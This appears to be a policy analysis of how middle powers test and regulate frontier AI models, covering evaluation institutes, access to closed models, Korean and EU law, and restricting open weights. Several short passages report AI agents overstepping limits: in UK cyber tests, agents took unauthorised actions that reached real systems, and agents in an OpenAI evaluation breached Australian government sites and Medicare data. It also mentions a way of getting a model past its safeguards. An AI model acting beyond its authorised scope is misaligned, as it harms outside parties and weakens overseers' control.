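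| Body | Does it test frontier models itself? | How does it get access? | Can it compel a developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Yes, over 30 models by October 2025 | Voluntary agreement | No |
| Japan | The government evaluates by agreement; the institute mainly designed methods in 2024 | Agreement, or terms of government purchases | No |
| Korea | No information | No information | No, although the AI Framework Act binds developers |
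| Singapore | Had tested one by 2024 | Working relationships with developers | No |
| Canada | Still building this up | Agreement | No |
| France | Develops tests and runs evaluation campaigns | No information | No |
| India | No information | No information | No |
| Australia | Planned | No information | No |
| EU AI Office | Has the power to; buys in some of the work | Legal powers | Yes, with fines |

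The UK and the EU have opposite weaknesses. The UK's AISI has testers but no statutory mandate, and it examines the models that companies choose to submit. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the company, tell ministers or publish its findings. In a written answer of April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions, and that the UK prefers to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

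The EU AI Office can evaluate a model, require the provider to correct a problem and impose fines, but it buys some of the expertise from outside. METR has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of a model, one of five systemic risk areas for which the Office sought outside help. The European Commission has also promised to fund a European evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, by 2027. If the components of capacity multiply, as Bach and Newman argue, neither the Office nor the UK institute scores highly yet. The EU's gap is probably easier to fill with money, since the Office can hire contractors to run tests, whereas the UK institute needs an act of Parliament to gain legal authority.

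An institute without a statute is also exposed to changes of government. The American institute had only an executive order behind it, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of protecting US companies from foreign regulation. This was a "collapse" according to hey.paris, which urges Australia to put its own institute into law. That word looks too strong, since the renamed centre was testing Kimi K3 alongside AISI a year later. But its mission changed without a vote in Congress, and a British minister could change AISI's mission in the same way.

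Some governments have found partial substitutes for enforcement powers. Japan uses its own purchasing, through a 2026 guideline that requires suppliers of generative AI to the government to meet testing requirements, with checks before release and after any major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the guideline may have more influence than its formal requirements suggest. However, it binds only companies that want to sell to the Japanese government.

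### Access depends on the developer

Anyone can pay for an account to see how a released product behaves. But a regulator deciding whether to license a model needs access before release, and AISI's strongest tests also required the model with its safeguards switched off, which only the developer can arrange. Schwab and colleagues note that even evaluators who get this kind of access find it inconsistent, and developers allow them only days, while METR needs at least a week or two.

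The UK's AISI has done best under these conditions. It tests models both before and after deployment, always "in voluntary collaboration" with the developer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was the first to ask. Expertise can therefore earn access, which is encouraging for a small country that can afford one excellent team.

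Companies may also find it easier to admit a tester who can't punish them. The Centre for Future Generations expected the EU AI Office to have a harder time winning developers' trust because it is both evaluator and enforcer. It was less sure about the UK, where the Labour Party had just won an election after promising binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. Such rules might damage relations with the companies or stop them from backing out of their voluntary commitments.

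Two years later the voluntary system was still in place and under more pressure. In the Commons in May 2026, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough and wanted enforceable standards, according to a Westminster Brief transcript. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In its report, the institute praised AISI's technical ability but objected that AISI depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action.

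Over four days in late July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, some of which reached real systems outside the test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI found no resulting harm, and that Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation. An institute with fewer engineers than AISI would presumably find it harder to contain such agents, which would give a developer a legitimate reason to refuse it a model with the safeguards off.

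By October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" between staying in touch with the leading AI powers and answering louder calls for regulation. The government's spending plans that month had a similar tension. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan argued that the country could not rely entirely on technology built overseas, but the same package includes a biosecurity initiative to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models, more than the new public money for AISI.

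### Fifty organisations and a US order

Access became a public issue outside the UK in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to members of the Project Glasswing consortium. Siddharth Yadav, writing for the think tank ORF Middle East, puts the membership at about fifty organisations. Within weeks Anthropic proposed to expand the consortium to 120, but the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. No company outside the US had publicly joined when Yadav wrote.

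Financial supervisors elsewhere had to work out whether a model they couldn't examine could break into their banks. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called publicly for European access. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments company. But the Swiss regulator FINMA warned that uncontrolled, broad availability of such models would itself be a systemic risk. A government can consistently want access for its own testers but not for everyone else.

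Singapore was the frankest. In answer to several members of parliament on 5 May, MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry, stated that the government had no access to Mythos, that it knew of no local bank with access, and that it did not assume it would always get early access to every frontier model. The reply continues: "without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves." (Yadav attributes the statement to Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state. In the Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2026), the minister, Josephine Teo, calls it "my reply".)

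Singapore isn't short of expertise by the standards of this group. Its institute had already tested a frontier model by 2024, and its government publishes one of the few official toolkits that name specific attacks on AI systems. Its case suggests that a country with competent testers can still lack access to models. Legal powers might not have secured that access either. The EU AI Office supervises models once they reach the European market, and a preview limited to a few dozen organisations, none publicly known to be European, may never reach it.

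The ministry fell back on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the AI companies. In its reply, it also played down the importance of Mythos, describing the model as one more step on a continuum and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as comparable and more widely available. It predicted that open-source models would probably reach similar capabilities within months, which fits AISI's estimate that they lag by four to seven months at hacking. A country that cannot test Mythos itself has little choice but to wait and see.

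By July the US government had ordered Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models closed to foreigners, and a Singaporean member of parliament asked how the country would secure access against further restrictions. In its written reply, MDDI (2026) said it expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access for the foreseeable future, and that Singapore would spread its risk by dealing with several providers. It said most of the country's industry, government and research could manage with models already available, and only a small share of demand, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, benefits from frontier models. This is a sensible answer about using AI but a less reassuring one about testing it, because cybersecurity is where an institute most needs the strongest model.

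A middle power that wants to test a closed American model before release therefore needs permission from the developer and, at least in practice, from Washington. Either can refuse, and the middle power can't appeal. The UK has had better access than most, and AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July. But Kelly reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models, which suggests that the UK's access depends on the same permissions.

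### Testing models that anyone can download

On 24 April 2026, while Mythos was available to about fifty organisations, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro under a licence that lets anyone use them. Any government could have started testing the model that day. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it without needing DeepSeek's agreement.

An institute that has downloaded a model needs no permission to test it. It can take as long as it likes, remove the safeguards, retrain the model to look for hidden abilities and publish the results without clearing them with anyone. Because the file stays the same, another institute can repeat the test on exactly the same model a year later, by which time a hosted model may have changed several times.

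This leads to an argument that poor access to closed models gives a country a reason to want open release, whether or not it could prevent it. If a country's institute has no statutory powers and no reliable access to closed models, open-weight models are the only advanced models it can count on being able to examine. If the government restricted their release, the institute could no longer count on having advanced models to examine, and the country would depend on models it must take on trust. A country like the UK, with good access to closed models, would lose less.

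The argument is coherent, but there is little sign that it has persuaded governments. Singapore said in its July reply that it argues internationally for an open AI ecosystem, but its stated reason was to keep a choice of suppliers, and it did not mention testing.

Another weakness in the argument is that being able to test a model is no substitute for being able to control it. If a closed model that no institute has examined turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can still withdraw it. A government that prefers open models so that its institute can test them is accepting a danger it can measure but can't remove. That may be reasonable for a model of moderate ability, but it's much harder to defend for one that could help someone build a weapon.

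Computing cost, the most obvious practical limit, is small for simple tests. The full set of AISI-style hacking tests discussed earlier would cost about $310 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price. That price assumes that another company runs the model. An institute with confidential test questions may not want to send them to a commercial host, and retraining the model requires rented or owned hardware and much more money. The cheap tests also reveal the least about what the model could do after other people modify it.

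Lack of skill is a more serious obstacle, and openness does not remove it. A weak team that downloads a model will probably get a low score when testing it and may conclude that the model is safe. Over several years, a new institute might build a skilled team by practising on open models, and the Australian institute could start doing so without anyone's permission.

An institute that tests only open-weight models also learns roughly what the leading closed models could do months earlier, not what they can do now. According to Yadav, the American centre judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the best US models, a slightly longer lag than AISI estimated for hacking alone. Testing can also miss flaws in the open models themselves. Yadav points out that their training data and methods usually stay secret, so an openly licensed model can still contain a hidden backdoor or bias. He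 describes the choice between closed American models and open Chinese ones as a choice between two kinds of dependency.

Tests that start after a model is published come too late to inform a licensing decision, but their results can still help defenders. Singapore's ministry told parliament that when it sees credible evidence of a material risk, it advises the owners of critical infrastructure to patch and harden their systems. Its Cyber Security Agency also has legal authority to direct these owners, but that authority does not extend to developers whose models make attacks easier.

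Kimi K3 is a partial exception to the timing problem, since AISI and its American counterpart assessed it before its weights were due out. When a developer sells access to a hosted version before publishing the weights, any institute can pay to test the model in between, though only with its safeguards on. A government could try to require a gap of, say, eight weeks, which would give even a small institute time to test the model without negotiating for access. But this would itself be a release restriction, and it would depend on foreign developers complying.

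## Whether a small state's law can reach a foreign developer

A government can pass a law requiring eight weeks between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights, but it may not be able to make a company in California or Hangzhou obey. Lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the right to make a rule, from jurisdiction to enforce it. The classic statement of this distinction comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which France disputed Turkey's right to try a French officer after a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to people and events abroad, but barred them from exercising power on another state's territory without permission. Korean officials therefore can't search a company's office in San Francisco, even if a Korean statute clearly covers the company. American courts also generally won't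 collect another country's fines.

A state has the strongest ground for applying its law to a developer that operates in its territory, because officials can reach the developer's staff, servers and bank accounts. A state can also apply its law to a developer's actions abroad because of their effects at home. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US competition law to foreign aluminium companies that had agreed abroad to limit what they sent to the United States. A third ground is market access, which a state can make conditional on compliance. Foreign drug makers, for example, submitted to American inspections because they wanted American customers.

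Jurisdiction based on a model's effects within a country covers the most developers but gives officials the least power over them. The power a state gets from controlling access to its market depends on how much the developer wants to sell there. A developer that publishes its weights for free can have effects in every country while owning and selling nothing in most of them.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

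Washington could reach Anthropic much more easily because the company is based in the United States. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that both models now needed an export licence. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the requirement covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, with financial and civil penalties for disobedience. It made no exception for foreign governments, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend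 access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included.

The government had very little technical evidence when it did this. Amazon researchers had reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Lutnick's letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Even so, the episode casts doubt on the premise that a state must be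 able to judge a model before it can restrict it. Officials with enough authority over the developer could act first and examine the evidence afterwards, at the risk of withdrawing a harmless product from a great many people.

The government has never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to cut off all foreigners from a product that was not already under export controls. An executive order issued on 2 June had even set up a voluntary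 testing scheme that deliberately avoided licensing.

On 26 June, without being ordered to, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request, but objects that such a process should not become the long-term default. The letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier presumably made the request harder to refuse. The public launch followed on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's testing centre had run additional tests and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. That account of the approval comes from an unnamed source cited by Axios, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout,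 Axios reports*.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work beside the official testers, and computing power for their research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

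These events depended on Anthropic and OpenAI being American companies that held the only copies of their models. No middle power has a frontier developer in that position. European and Indian customers lost access in June because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

### South Korea's Act and its decree

South Korea's AI law covers systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The law, titled *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* in a 2025 English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists an amended version promulgated two days earlier. Guidelines from the science ministry, which enforces the Act, fill in much of what the statute leaves vague, but according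 to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they only interpret the law and are not binding.

The Act's safety duties apply to "high-performance AI". To qualify under the government's decree, a system must reach the 10²⁶ threshold, use state-of-the-art AI technology, and pose a serious and widespread risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

Some summaries mention only the compute threshold, which makes the law look broader than it is. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* expects the technical thresholds to catch only a very limited set of advanced models. The extra conditions also require work that a compute threshold normally spares a regulator. Anyone can compare a declared figure with 10²⁶, but deciding whether a model's risk is serious enough takes people who can evaluate models, and a developer that disagrees has two more grounds for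 dispute.

A developer whose system meets all three conditions must run a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry, but it doesn't need approval before release. Even under full enforcement, the closest thing to a release restriction in this part of the Korean Act is the ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation.

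The ministry needs somebody to send the order to. A foreign company without a Korean office must name a domestic representative if it crosses any one of several size thresholds. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, lists them:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
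- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company fined for ignoring a stop or correction order may also have to name a representative. When the ministry presented its plans in September 2025, it expected OpenAI and Google to be among the companies affected, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

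The penalties are very small. Article 43 of the Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $21,000, for failing to name a representative or for ignoring a stop or correction order, according to Hamamoto (2026), a consultant who writes guides for Japanese companies. A company at the total-revenue threshold takes in that much in about sixteen minutes.

For now the ministry isn't collecting even this. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, it has announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations, correction orders and fines. Investigators will act in the meantime only in exceptional cases, which Digital Today lists as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. According to an earlier IAPP analysis, foreign companies that fail to name a representative won't be fined during this period either, and ministry documents quoted there describe the intended effect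 as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". In Bach and Newman's terms, the Korean government has deliberately set both the likelihood and the size of a penalty close to zero, as part of what it calls "minimum regulation". Distance from the developers doesn't explain that choice, since the legislature could have written a fine of 30 billion won into the statute instead of 30 million.

### A lab with no Korean customers

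A small foreign lab could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publish the weights on an American model-sharing site without selling anything or running a service in Korea. Anyone in Seoul could still download them.

The ministry's first problem is whether the Act covers the foreign lab. The ministry could argue that the model affects Korean users as soon as a Korean company builds a product on it. The lab would answer that the Korean company affected those users by offering the product, and that a file on a foreign server affects nobody until someone runs it. The Act's wording allows either reading.

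If the ministry won that argument, it would have to show that the model is high-performance. The downloaded file doesn't include the compute figure, so officials would depend on the lab's declaration or outside estimates. They would then have to establish the other two conditions themselves.

The duty to name a representative probably wouldn't apply. The lab is small, with no AI revenue, no daily users in Korea and far less than 1 trillion won in total revenue. The remaining trigger is a previous fine for ignoring an order, but the ministry would have to serve and enforce that order without a representative. A lab that belongs to a large group may have to name one, because the total-revenue test appears to count worldwide income. Alibaba, for example, would easily exceed the threshold.

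If the ministry fined the lab anyway, it would have a claim for 30 million won against a company with no Korean assets, and foreign courts would be unlikely to enforce it. The ministry could reach the Korean companies that use the model, which are themselves AI business operators under the Act. As a result, a law with worldwide scope mainly affects domestic firms.

### The EU's reach over open-weight models

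The EU's AI Act binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Act's recitals list software libraries, programming interfaces and direct downloads among the ways to do this. A company that posts free weights where Europeans can download them can fall under the Act even if it has no European customers. A university or a hobbyist has a better chance of staying outside the Act because the definition refers to commercial activity.

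Developers of open models get a partial exemption. All providers must adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Ordinarily they must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative inside it. These additional duties don't apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and use. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or excludes certain users doesn't qualify, so several models that their developers call open don't get the exemption.

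The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU's threshold and well under half of Korea's.

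A compute threshold can also miss strong open models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained V3, released at the end of 2024, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. Unless the Commission designates such a model, the EU requires at most a copyright policy and a data summary from its developer.

| | South Korea | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to a foreign developer | Its AI system affects Korean users or markets | It places a model on the EU market, free or paid |
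| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations, plus two more conditions | 10²⁵ operations, a presumption the developer can contest |
| Local representative | Above a size threshold, or after a fine | All providers from outside the EU, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Highest fine for the developer | 30 million won (about $21,000) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
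| Enforcement | Mostly deferred for at least a year from January 2026 | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power is closer to a release restriction than anything in Korean law, but the Commission can use it only after the model is on the market.

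At 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the small lab's model is far over this law's threshold, so the lab would owe the Commission a notification, adversarial testing, incident reports and a representative in the EU. If it ignored all of this, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, several hundred times the Korean maximum, even if it had no turnover. But like the Korean ministry, the Commission would have nobody in the EU to serve, no assets to seize and no foreign court to help. The fine would mainly be a barrier to future business in Europe, which may seriously deter an ambitious start-up but means little to a lab with no such plans.

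### When a firm would sooner leave

Competition lawyers worked through this problem years before AI regulators did. Michal Gal, an Israeli legal scholar, made the argument in *Competition Policy for Small Market Economies* (2003) and again in *Antitrust in a Globalized Economy* (2009), which deals with small and developing countries. If a merger between two multinationals raises prices in a small country, that country's competition authority has jurisdiction because of the merger's effects there and could prohibit it. But sales there are a tiny part of the companies' business, so they would stop selling in the country rather than give up the merger. Their departure would hurt local consumers more than the higher prices would. Because both sides know this, the authority doesn't prohibit the merger, or the companies don't believe it would enforce the prohibition.

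The threat therefore has to pass two tests. The company gives in only if complying costs less than *π*, the profit it makes in that country, as Bach and Newman's condition already implies. The state carries out its threat only if

*H* > *W*

where *H* is the harm from the conduct and *W* the loss the country suffers when the company leaves. Say a testing duty costs a developer $4 million a year. In a country where it earns $1 million it would rather leave, and where it earns $50 million it would comply. The second condition explains why a regulator with full legal authority may never use it. Gal's point is that excluding a company also punishes the country that does it, so a small country is less likely to go through with it.

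Disputes over news on digital platforms have tested this argument. In February 2021 Facebook removed news from its Australian service over a proposed law that would make it pay publishers, and it restored the news about a week later, after the government agreed to amendments. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped carrying news there in August, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Both companies had threatened to drop news over the same law, and they probably acted differently because a search engine loses more without news than a social network does. Gal's argument therefore depends partly on the product as well as the country, and a small state may have leverage over one developer and none over another.

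Gal's reasoning needs some changes before it applies to AI releases. A competition authority wants the company to stay and behave better, so a withdrawal defeats its purpose. A state that restricts a release may want the withdrawal. If Singapore ordered a developer not to offer a hosted model there and the developer left, Singapore would have achieved its aim, though its own businesses would be worse off. The threat to leave is therefore strongest against conditional rules, where the state wants the model on the market after testing or with reports, and weaker against a ban.

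If a developer publishes its model's weights and earns nothing in a country, its *π* there is zero and it will refuse any duty that costs money. The state loses nothing if the developer leaves, because anyone can still get the weights, but for the same reason the state is no safer. Small countries could raise *π* by threatening to act together, but only against a developer that wants to sell to at least one of them.

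### Whether AI compliance can be split by market

Most of Gal's argument doesn't apply to the EU because its market is so large. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, describes in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how European rules spread to companies worldwide without any treaty. She gives five conditions: a large market, the regulatory capacity to enforce rules, a preference for strict rules, a target that can't move elsewhere (such as consumers rather than capital), and production that a company can't or won't divide between markets. If all five hold, the company applies the European rule everywhere because one standard is cheaper than two.

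Most middle powers do not meet the first condition. For the EU, the dispute is about the last one. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected the effect for parts of the AI Act, especially among large US technology companies whose systems the Act treats as high-risk. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution thought that companies would adapt many systems for Europe alone. He reasoned that a hiring tool built for one employer is easy to adjust locally, while software inside a product sold worldwide or a platform that spans countries is not. Both works were written before the EU had decided what to require of general-purpose models, so neither settles the question for those models.

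Whether a small state's law can reach a foreign developer probably depends on the duty it imposes. A developer tests a model once, and the results hold wherever people use it, so testing and documentation done for the EU benefit other countries too. A change to the training data also applies everywhere unless the developer trains a second model. But a hosted service can easily differ by country in its filters, labels and launch date, and companies already launch some products in Europe months after the United States. If the EU delayed a hosted model by eight weeks, the developer could still launch on schedule elsewhere, and no other middle power would gain anything from the delay except perhaps information.

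The American order in June was hard to apply to only some users because it covered foreigners wherever they were. Anthropic could have blocked its service by country, but it couldn't tell a German in Ohio from an American there, so it shut the service down worldwide.

Developers of open weights can use licences to exclude particular jurisdictions. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2, released in 2024, withheld rights to the vision models from people living in the EU and companies based there, though they could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta had earlier held such models back, blaming Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, an open-weight video generator, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Such clauses take almost no effort to write, and they don't prevent people in the excluded places from downloading the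 models.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a system for the European market, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. A European start-up that used an excluded model with systemic risk would have to evaluate a model it did not help train, which would give it a strong reason to choose another. The rule could therefore keep some models out of European products by regulating companies already within the EU's reach.

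The developers with the most European business to lose have behaved as Bradford would predict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that the Commission offered in 2025 as a way to show compliance with the Act. Meta refused, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese company, although Chinese developers had by then published some of the strongest open-weight models.

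### What local customers add

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. In June, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model had breached several Australian government websites during an evaluation, and on 18 June they accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. The company said the agents had accessed no personal health records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports the company admitted its initial responses "fell short".

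Australia has an unusually strong legal claim because the websites belong to its government, but an Australian committee can't in practice force a witness to travel from California. OpenAI came to protect its business, since ChatGPT has Australian users and the company wants to persuade the public that it can develop and test its technology there responsibly. Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches and regular updates, and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said the company would support tighter rules in Australia and elsewhere, including mandatory reporting of breaches.

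A duty to report burdens OpenAI far less than a delayed release would, so his support is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a release restriction. OpenAI's cooperation was also limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing, which The Straits Times thought would make it less prominent. The Australian government has its own reasons for restraint. It has set up a task force on the breaches and is considering further regulation, but it also wants American AI companies to invest in research and development in Australia, and those companies can threaten to invest elsewhere.

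## Whether a restriction holds once weights are public

Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, on 27 July 2026 (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). OpenAI sent an executive to Sydney because it wanted to keep its Australian business, but most people who hold a copy of K3 have no such reason to answer a government's letter. A government that objects to the model therefore has to work out who has the weights and which of those people it can act against.

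### From the original host to private copies

Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris, so American and French authorities can act against its staff and accounts, while most other governments can only ask it to remove a model. ModelScope, its main Chinese counterpart, belongs to Alibaba. A model on both sites stays online unless both companies, which are under rival governments, remove it.

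A government can also order its internet providers to block the host. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, yet Chinese users get the same files from mirrors, which are sites that copy everything on the original. If China's filtering can't keep the files out, a country with lighter controls is unlikely to do better. Blocking the site to stop one model would also cut off easy access to the rest, and Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there in July 2025.

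A developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded its weights. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a toxicity test that the company required. Other people had already downloaded the files, and they reposted them, which the licence allowed. A licensing body ordering a withdrawal could not expect better conditions, since the developer was willing, the host cooperated and only about a day had passed.

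Model weights can spread without a central host. Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week somebody had put it on BitTorrent, a network whose users pass pieces of a file to one another as they download it. Mistral later chose the same network to launch its first model. No company runs the network, so a court has no central operator to order to remove a file. The police can seize a disk if they know who has it, but nobody keeps a list of who holds copies. Cheung and Wang make the same point about altered copies, which neither the developer nor a regulator can track once people pass them on.

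Developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, Cheung and Wang report. Some are backed by governments that might want to restrict the originals. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme, is built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. If Japan banned DeepSeek V3, it would have to decide whether the ban also covered Rakuten's model. People discovered the connection by reading Rakuten's configuration files, which a more careful developer could have edited. In that case, officials would need specialists to compare the weights themselves, so enforcing a ban on altered versions would run into the same shortage of expertise.

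### What a refused licence can still change

Suppose Canada required a licence for open-weight models and refused one for K3, while Moonshot published the model lawfully in China and through an American site. Canadians could still download it, and so could a criminal in another country who wanted to attack a Canadian hospital. The refusal would reduce only the risk from people in Canada who obeyed the law or gave up at the first obstacle.

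A restriction would still have some effects after the weights are public. Canada could forbid companies to run the model on servers in the country, stop businesses from selling products built on it, and keep it out of government purchasing. These measures matter more for very large models, which are much easier to download than to run. At one byte each, DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters fit on an ordinary external drive, but running the model well takes roughly 671 gigabytes of fast memory. The best graphics cards for home use have about 32 gigabytes, so most users would have to rent servers.

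Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban can still work once weights are public. It says people who want a dangerous model have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it with a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these. The article compares this with gun laws, which protect the public even though some criminals still get guns. A senior engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, also pointed to limits on who can run a model, but to play down the risk of release. He told Cheung and Wang he thought that publishing today's largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to run them at a threatening scale.

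This argument is good for the United States. It is weaker for Canada, which can order a data centre in Montreal to stop running K3 but not one in Virginia or Singapore. It fails for small models. DeepSeek published reduced versions of R1 along with the full model, and the smallest run on a laptop.

Research on pirated films gives some idea of how much it helps to make public files harder to get. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied British internet users after courts ordered providers to block pirate sites. When only The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, most users moved to other pirate sites. After providers blocked 53 sites at once in 2014, users pirated less and used paid services more. The wider block did change the behaviour of ordinary people, though they had a legal alternative. With a dangerous model, the worry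 is a few determined people, each of whom needs to get a copy only once.

The refusal would also hurt legitimate users at home, who are the people most likely to obey it. In a survey that the start-up investor Y Combinator and others cited to Washington, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Cybersecurity teams use them too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, because hosted models had refused.

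### Blocking a service

Governments have had more success with hosted chatbots and apps. Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek's app in early 2025. In January 2026 three Asian countries blocked Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, after users got it to produce sexualised images of real women and children.

| Measure | What the authority stopped | How long | What the company changed | Were weights still available? |
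| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 30 January 2025 | Use of Italian users' personal data; the app had left Italian app stores a day earlier | No end date announced | Nothing at first | Yes, throughout |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 15 February 2025 | New downloads of the app; existing users and the website carried on | About ten weeks | Privacy terms for Korea; an end to sending users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate | Yes, throughout |
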